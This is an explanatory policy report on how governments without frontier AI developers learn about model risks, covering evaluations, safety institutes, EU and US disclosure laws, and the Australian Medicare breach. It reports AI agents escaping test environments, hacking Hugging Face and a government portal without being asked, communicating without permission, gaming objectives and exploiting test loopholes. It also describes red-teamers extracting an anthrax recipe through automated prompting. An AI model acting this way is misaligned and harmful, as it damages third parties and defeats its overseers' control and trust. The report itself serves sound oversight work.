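# How AI safety expertise reaches governments that lack frontier AI developers

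## Governments without a frontier developer, and what they need to know

Most governments have to make decisions about advanced AI models built by foreign companies, because the leading developers are based in the United States or China. Other countries buy these models, connect them to public services, and deal with the consequences when they fail or are misused. To do this well, their governments need to know what a model can do, how it fails, and whether its safeguards work. Most of that knowledge starts inside the companies, and it has to reach an official in Nairobi, Ottawa or Seoul who usually cannot inspect the model and may have a week to decide.

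### Which governments these are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A host state is a state where such a company has its headquarters. Sorting countries into hosts and non-hosts requires a more exact threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in a Californian statute, Senate Bill 53, of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. It classifies a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published third-party estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model above that threshold by 30 July 2026.

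The threshold is only a proxy for capability, since it measures training effort and a skilled team can get more capability out of fewer operations. But it makes sense to draw the line at training, because a model acquires its capabilities there and every product that runs on the model inherits them. A host state can attach conditions to the training itself. Other governments deal with the finished model, so they have to influence the firms that deploy it, the agencies that buy it and the platforms that carry its output. Schwab and colleagues describe them as governing models from companies they "cannot license or tax".

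The European Union is a partial exception. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers of large general-purpose models, and its AI Office can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. But this is control over market access, which works only for a market that developers badly want to keep.

Schwab and colleagues call a jurisdiction an AI middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but still has power through its market, regional influence or rule-making. Their twenty cases include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru as well as Japan and Germany. Earlier writers on AI used the term only for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which excluded countries that are drafting some of the most demanding rules. Many governments without a frontier developer are not middle powers in either sense, and they face the same questions with less leverage.

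France comes closest to having a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues place the general-purpose models of Mistral AI, a Paris company, below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. In October 2026, after their cut-off date, Mistral launched a bigger model, Large 4. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. Even if each processor sustained a good rate of 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, two months would give about 4 × 10^25, less than half the threshold. The model's performance also suggests that Mistral is not yet at the frontier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks it as the best model from outside the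 United States and China, but behind at least five Chinese models that anyone can download. France therefore still counts as a government without a frontier developer, though a training run a few times larger would change that.

Canada's Cohere also falls below the threshold for estimated computing, but its case shows a different weakness in the rule. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reports that Cohere plans to merge with the German firm Aleph Alpha, and that the combined company will have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. If that company ever crosses the threshold, a test based on headquarters will assign it to both Canada and Germany.

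Whether Britain has a frontier developer is contested, because the answer depends on whether one goes by a company's headquarters or its owner. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014 (Fortune, 2025). *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a ranking of countries by AI activity, credits Britain with hosting DeepMind, and Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, call it the most influential British AI company. But Schwab and colleagues list Britain among the non-hosts, and The Indian Express described it in October 2026 as "not home to any major AI developers". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat every state except the United States and China as "dependent" to some degree. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 5* (2024) describes DeepMind as a symbol both of British strength in AI and of the country's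 inability to compete at the frontier without American patronage.

Ownership looks like a better guide than location here. Parliament could legislate for work done in London, whereas France and Kenya have no such power over any frontier laboratory. But it has not done so, and British officials test Google's newest Gemini model under a voluntary agreement, as they do with models from companies that have no roots in London. In its access to information, Britain is therefore similar to governments that lack a frontier developer, though it is better connected than most of them.

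### Five decisions

Officials in these governments need answers to fairly specific questions, which differ between departments, but they do not need to know how to train a model.

In cyber defence, an agency that decides how quickly hospitals, banks and power companies must repair known weaknesses needs to know how soon an unskilled attacker could download a model that can break into networks like theirs. Recent tests give part of the answer. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for anyone to download, on a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, completed it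 six or seven times in ten. Britain's AI Security Institute found that other recent downloadable models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can therefore plan on the basis that many attackers may have the cyber capabilities of today's best closed models in about half a year.

Governments buying AI have to consider supply as well as safety, because a supplier's own government could have the model switched off while a public service depends on it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American frontier developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the suspension lasted until Washington lifted the controls.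 Government users in allied countries had no warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, no contractual remedy. Buyers can also ask for evidence of safety, as Japan's 2026 procurement guideline does, but someone in the ministry must be able to assess it.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools on its own) hacked an Australian government website, one of several such cases mentioned in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An official responding to the incident would want to know whether the same model had done this to anyone else and whether the developer had stopped it. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for answering the first question in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Every reporting duty they identified asks one actor to report on what is within its own control, and no body is assigned to receive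 reports of a fault that has small effects in many places.

Regulators must decide, for example, whether special duties should apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that any model above 10^25 carries systemic risk, meaning the potential for serious harm on a large scale. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds two further conditions, so this model would fall under the European rules but not the Korean ones. A legislature that copies either threshold adopts a judgement about danger that it may be unable to check. Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, thinks these governments should largely give up on constraining frontier development and instead govern how models are deployed. Regulators would then face different questions, but they would still need to know how the models fail in use.

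For these governments, AI diplomacy now involves choosing which international groups to join. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported, that would rule out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. A foreign ministry therefore needs to know which models, chips and safety information its country would lose if one side shut it out, and its lawyers cannot work that out without technical help.

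### Evaluations and AI safety institutes

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The simulated corporate network is one example. Another is red-teaming, in which testers try to persuade or trick a model into giving help it should refuse. A third compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model. Schwab and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the model, from verification, which checks whether somebody's claims about it are true. Audits and certificates are forms of verification. A developer may publish good measurements that no outsider has verified, so an official who reads "tested" in a sales document should ask whether it means evaluated or verified.

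An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI and advises the state on it, whatever its official name. Britain founded the first as the AI Safety Institute and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the science and technology ministry. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries.

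These institutes measure and advise rather than regulate. Of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on the goodwill of companies and the US government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before British testers saw them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

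### From Bletchley to late 2026

Britain convened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up its institute the same month. Ritchie and colleagues report that 27 countries attended, and describe the resulting declaration as the first major one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Later summits met in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Governments also linked their institutes in a network, which took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Legislation from the same period includes the EU's AI Act (2024), California's Senate Bill 53 (September 2025) and the Korean decree that contains the 10^26 threshold (January 2026).

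From late 2025, incidents and American decisions about access began to draw attention away from the summits. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the tactical work. The export directive followed in June 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. The White House request came in September, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption to British access lasted 17 days. By November, OpenAI, under political pressure, had signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from within.

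### Four kinds of expertise, and the route they take

"Expertise" covers several things here, and they do not travel in the same way.

Published research is the easiest kind of expertise to share, since anyone can copy it, but an official still has to find the relevant paper among thousands, judge it, and hope that it is still accurate. Schwab and colleagues' careful survey closed at the end of July 2026, and by early October France had a larger model than those it covered. Because the subject was moving so fast, Woodward and Rogoyski released their article without waiting for peer review, which got it to readers sooner but with less checking.

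Evaluation results lose their meaning when quoted without the test conditions, which happens easily because a score fits in a sentence. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure the most those models could do, so the figures do not describe what an ordinary customer gets. A minister who hears only "six or seven times in ten" will draw the wrong conclusion about the product on sale. Some results also require access to a model before its release, and whoever grants that access has a say in who learns the outcome.

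Outsiders learn non-public facts about a model only if the developer agrees to share them or a law forces it to. For example, ITPro reports that under OpenAI's November agreements, assessors can, depending on the evaluation, see saved versions of a model from different points in training, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. All four assessors are private organisations, and a foreign government will learn what they publish.

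The judgement of experienced people is the hardest kind of expertise to write down. Someone who has tested twenty models can tell whether a strange result is a bug in the test or a warning about the model. This knowledge spreads through hiring, secondment and long conversation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with drawing top technical staff into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers. Schwab and colleagues found that documents alone were not enough when they studied Japanese guidance. Their coding showed no legally binding rules, and they learned only from an interview with a Japanese expert that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an instruction to obey.

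Knowledge about a model tends to pass from the developer to a tester, then to an intermediary (a person or body that selects, explains or passes on research for officials), and finally to the official who decides. Suppose a developer's engineers notice that a new model sometimes conceals failed steps in its work. A tester with access to the logs confirms this and measures how often it happens. An adviser in a finance ministry reads the test report and condenses it into advice that the system should not reconcile accounts unless a human checks a sample. The official then decides whether to change the tender.

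The chain can break at any of these points. The engineers' employer may keep quiet, the tester may have signed a confidentiality agreement, the adviser may misread the report, and the official may have already promised the contract. In practice the chain is often shorter. One institute may both test and advise, or a company may brief a minister directly without any independent check of its claim. A tester can examine only what the developer makes available, and an adviser can explain only what the tester was free to share, so information lost near the developer limits what everyone further along can learn.

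## What developers keep private and what the law makes them disclose

Frontier developers learn about their models from records that nobody else has, such as training data, internal test results and logs of what the models did during development. Researchers call the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders can learn an information asymmetry. Disclosure laws in the European Union and some American states now narrow that gap, mainly for the authorities in those places. Other governments still depend on what companies choose to tell them. The Australian government, for example, learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its websites when the company emailed it 83 days later.

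### What outsiders cannot see

Training data strongly affects what a model can do. A health ministry might want to know whether a chatbot was trained on medical texts in the country's main languages, and a biosecurity agency might want to know whether it was trained on papers about making viruses more dangerous. Neither can reliably find out by using the chatbot. EU law requires a public summary of training content, but in August 2026 more than 30 companies had still not published a detailed one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

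Developers usually run many more tests than they publish, and they choose which results to describe. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but they cannot test earlier versions or switch off the safeguards. Published scores have also become harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders who see only the score have almost no chance of noticing this. They would need the full transcripts of the test runs, and might miss it even with them.

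Problems that engineers notice during development may stay inside the company for months. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The report described models gaming their objectives and communicating without permission. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary reposted by the Chinese business site Huxiu, relays a claim by security specialists that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication during tests in May and let the training continue. If this second-hand claim is right, the company had a warning sign about three months before the public got a full account.

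Companies also run models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The agent that broke into the Australian website was one of these and lacked the protections public models usually have. Foreign regulators could not have tested it and might not have known it existed.

Incidents involving such models are especially hard to discover from outside because the best evidence is often in the developer's logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its records of past training and test runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by early October the company had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Even with the money, a foreign government could not have run this search because it had no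 access to the data.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that published its training methods would give them to competitors, and a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could show others how to do the same. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) accepts that security concerns may stop a company from describing how it protects its model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. It adds that companies may lack the authority to disclose information they have shared with a government.

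Governments sometimes want secrecy too. When Australian officials learned of the break-in, the affected agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. His staff were still checking the logs and had not finished fixing the software.

But silence also protects companies from embarrassment, lawsuits, new regulation and launch delays, and outsiders usually cannot tell which motive a company has. One test is whether the company would give the same information to a regulator in confidence. Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish information, but a weak reason to withhold it from officials who are legally bound to protect it. Security is a stronger reason, because governments leak and some run offensive cyber operations. The security argument is strongest against sharing with many governments at once, which disadvantages those without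 a frontier developer because they would be the last to receive the information.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Information asymmetry makes this worse, because a company may already have some of the evidence that officials are waiting for.

### How much companies disclose

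Several groups of researchers have tried to measure disclosure. They score different things, so their percentages are not comparable with each other.

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile by checking whether developers disclose each of 100 items about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release. Part of the fall in the average reflects new items that made the test harder and a change in the companies included. Because the index counts disclosure of any kind, a company can also score well without revealing the safety problems that a regulator would most want to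 know about.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the commitments in twelve frontier safety frameworks. These are companies' published policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from their models. The 65 weighted criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from things that at least one competitor already does.

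The assessment counts transparency under governance, where the median score was 20%. That score also covers audits, board oversight and internal culture, so it is only a rough guide to what companies promise to tell governments. The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for an official trying to use them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that some had weakened their commitments without publishing a log of the changes. They scored only what the documents contain, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

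Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments that they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The companies had agreed, among other things, to share information on risks with governments and with each other. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on material it had published itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

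These scores understate what companies do in private, because a company that briefed American officials every week but published nothing about it would score zero for sharing information with government. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. The bias matters less for governments outside the United States, because a private briefing in Washington is of no use to officials in Canberra or Nairobi unless somebody passes it on. What companies publish is therefore close to what these governments get.

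### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has two levels of disclosure. Any provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, publish a summary of the content used to train the model, and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

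A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that carries systemic risk. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two to fifteen days after the company learns that its model was involved. It is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

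Little of this becomes public. Companies publish the training summaries, but the Code requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement guarantees confidentiality. A government without a frontier developer would first have to negotiate such an agreement, and the Commission could still decide what to share.

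The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. Failings such as inadequate safeguards can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models, so it does not depend only on the companies for information.

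Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The incidents of summer 2026 involved such models. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far regulators' powers reach in these cases, which include a Gemini model that got into three companies' systems during a test at Google. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, who argue that the rules do not cover testing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the rules apply from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

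The Commission's reading would cover most of the incidents that worry people, but it applies only after something has gone wrong. It would not clearly give the AI Office information about an unreleased model that was behaving badly inside the company. Some evidence suggests that developers prefer not to rely on the exemption. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act.

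### What the August requests produced

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the first requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday and, according to Huxiu, the day the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests.

The EU AI Office sent two sets of information requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to the companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first, but in October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*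 (2026) summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reports that the office wrote to the two companies after judging the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient.

The companies' responses are not public. Regnier said that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details. The AI Office may have learned a great deal from its requests, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did. The New Indian Express reports that the office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Brando Benifei, the negotiator, thinks is far too few. The main benefit to other governments so far is the list of topics. They could ask the same companies about these topics, but they would have no power to fine them for misleading answers.

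### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on publication, so foreign governments can read the same documents as Californians. Its main duties apply to developers that have crossed its training threshold of 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and explains the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published.

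Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass them to the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary. The statute does not provide for sharing the reports with other countries.

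The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model, but only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a foreign government's server without injuring anyone does not clearly qualify.

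California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. A law that makes companies publish their frameworks gives readers only the information those frameworks contain, and in 2025 they contained little.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the Californian law, it requires public safety frameworks and confidential incident reports, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own annual report. Here too, foreign governments can read the published documents but have no right to the incident reports. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law goes further in one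 respect by listing development itself among the activities that trigger regulation.

### The Medicare breach

Australia had no comparable law in 2026. Events there show how information about an incident spreads when the developer decides whom to tell and when.

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian eastern time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to another. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during its review of old runs, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency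 that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time.

The email went to an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws. It described how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the afternoon of 11 September. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, marked the incident as low impact, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening.

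The news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office. The Australian AI Safety Institute also heard on 19 September, and might have waited longer if a ministerial adviser had not asked the agency whether it had contacted the institute. The agency had not, because it was treating the matter as a cyber incident. The adviser suggested that it do so, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

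The breach happened 92 days before that Saturday. OpenAI did not notice it for about 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling anyone in Australia, and the last nine days passed inside the Australian government. A reporting law would mainly shorten the 29 days. It could not make a company notice an incident sooner unless it also required monitoring, and it would not have helped the warning get from a public inbox to the institute set up to understand such incidents. OpenAI's description of the event probably mattered too. Its email presented the event as a security vulnerability, and the agency's cyber staff handled it as one, although the more important news for the government was that an AI agent had broken into a server without anyone asking it to.

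Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later in September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's records.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, and had learned it was better to inform them "even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff chose the inbox because they had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts. Information Age reports that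 Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for sending it, but this is also the strongest argument for not relying on companies to volunteer such information, since a company that had stayed silent would probably have avoided discovery.

OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and to give them regular updates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company was also extending its review of test runs back to November 2025. By then, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, a speed Kwon attributed to new real-time monitoring. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. That is somewhat reassuring, but only Anthropic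 could do the search and nobody in Australia could check it.

Both companies acknowledged that reporting breaches by their agents was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Foreign laws would not have helped Australia much, because New York's was not yet in force, California's probably did not cover a breach without injuries, and a report under the European rules would have gone to Brussels.

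### Australia's response

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review that it had ordered after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the developer did not intend. This is more cautious than news reports suggested when they described the government's response as a decision to make reporting mandatory. Another recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. This protection may matter more than the penalties, because a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has a reason to have lawyers review the report before submitting it.

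The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. It is considering a criminal offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that legislation will go to parliament in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer reporters who asked whether the June breach would have violated the new rules. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

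The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Other countries whose websites OpenAI's agents may have visited therefore have its recommendations but not the findings behind them.

Australia is also trying to persuade AI companies to train models there, partly because the government believes this would give its authorities more "access and influence" with the companies. A reporting law can require a foreign company to disclose what it has found, but Australian officials would still have trouble checking the disclosure against logs held in California.

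## Who gets to test unreleased models, and what they pass on

A government that can test a model itself can check some of the developer's claims. Access before public release gives officials some time to act on what they find, and the developer may also switch off the model's safeguards for them. Few governments have this access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known tester outside the United States, and most other governments learn only what it publishes.

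### How a pre-release test works

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In July 2025, a parliamentarian asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

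The developer then provides a version of the model. Testers want one version without safeguards, to measure what a determined attacker could do, and one with safeguards, to see whether they can be bypassed. A New York Times report in The Indian Express describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. But developers do not tell AISI how they trained the model, so its staff cannot always explain the behaviour they measure.

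AISI runs its tests on Inspect, its own open-source software, which several other national institutes also use, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The tests take much longer to build than to run. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into it in a median of 15.4 hours. Testers with a few weeks therefore have to rely mostly on what they have already built. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that asks developers to give US agencies 30 days with a model before release. That is enough time to run existing tests many times, but not to build another simulation like Zero Energy if the model has an unexpected ability.

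AISI publishes some results but shares many others only with certain government agencies and companies. It withholds some because they describe flaws that a company has not yet fixed. AISI also needs companies to keep giving it access to new models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that a company with no legal duty to share may stop doing so if an institute mishandles its secrets. This probably gives developers some influence over what AISI publishes, even where AISI formally makes the decision.

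According to the New York Times report, AISI has roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, and many gave up pay packages worth millions. The British government has given the institute £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure seems to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller than the difference between these figures, but AISI is still larger and better funded.

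AISI's staff can be hard to reach even for British politicians. Byrne (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee, complained in a letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date in a parliamentary recess. A foreign ministry with no formal relationship with the institute is unlikely to get easier access.

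### What AISI found out about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public for fear that people would use it to find and exploit security flaws. The New York Times and CEPA, a Washington think tank, both reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

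AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI built. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

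These numbers depend on the test conditions. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial system. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

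The think tank CEPA wrote that AISI had warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI's text does not support this, and an official who read only CEPA's summary would have got a much more alarming message than the testers intended.

### What Canada and Norway could learn

Officials in Ottawa or Oslo could have followed most of this online. In April Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, its own account of how it had tested the model, with chapters on cyber attacks, autonomy, and chemical and biological weapons. AISI's findings, published on 13 April, were the first independent check by a government outside the United States. Two days later British ministers cited them in an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which also showed other governments how seriously Britain took the result. In June Epoch AI, a research organisation,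 compiled the public evidence on the model and examined the suspicion that Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

This was enough for some decisions. AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep comprehensive logs. A ministry could have turned this advice into instructions for hospitals or power companies within a week, without access to the model.

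It would also have had to follow later reports. On 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The April finding on Cooling Tower was out of date after a month, although the model's name had not changed.

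Canada was better placed than Norway to ask questions. It belongs to the international network of institutes, which Britain has coordinated since December 2025, as a minister said in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In late April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, named Canada, France and Germany as countries she wanted to work with on AI security, and said many others were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI. But members of the network had promised to share test results only "as appropriate", so membership did not entitle Canada to unpublished results. Norway's formal cooperation with AISI began in November.

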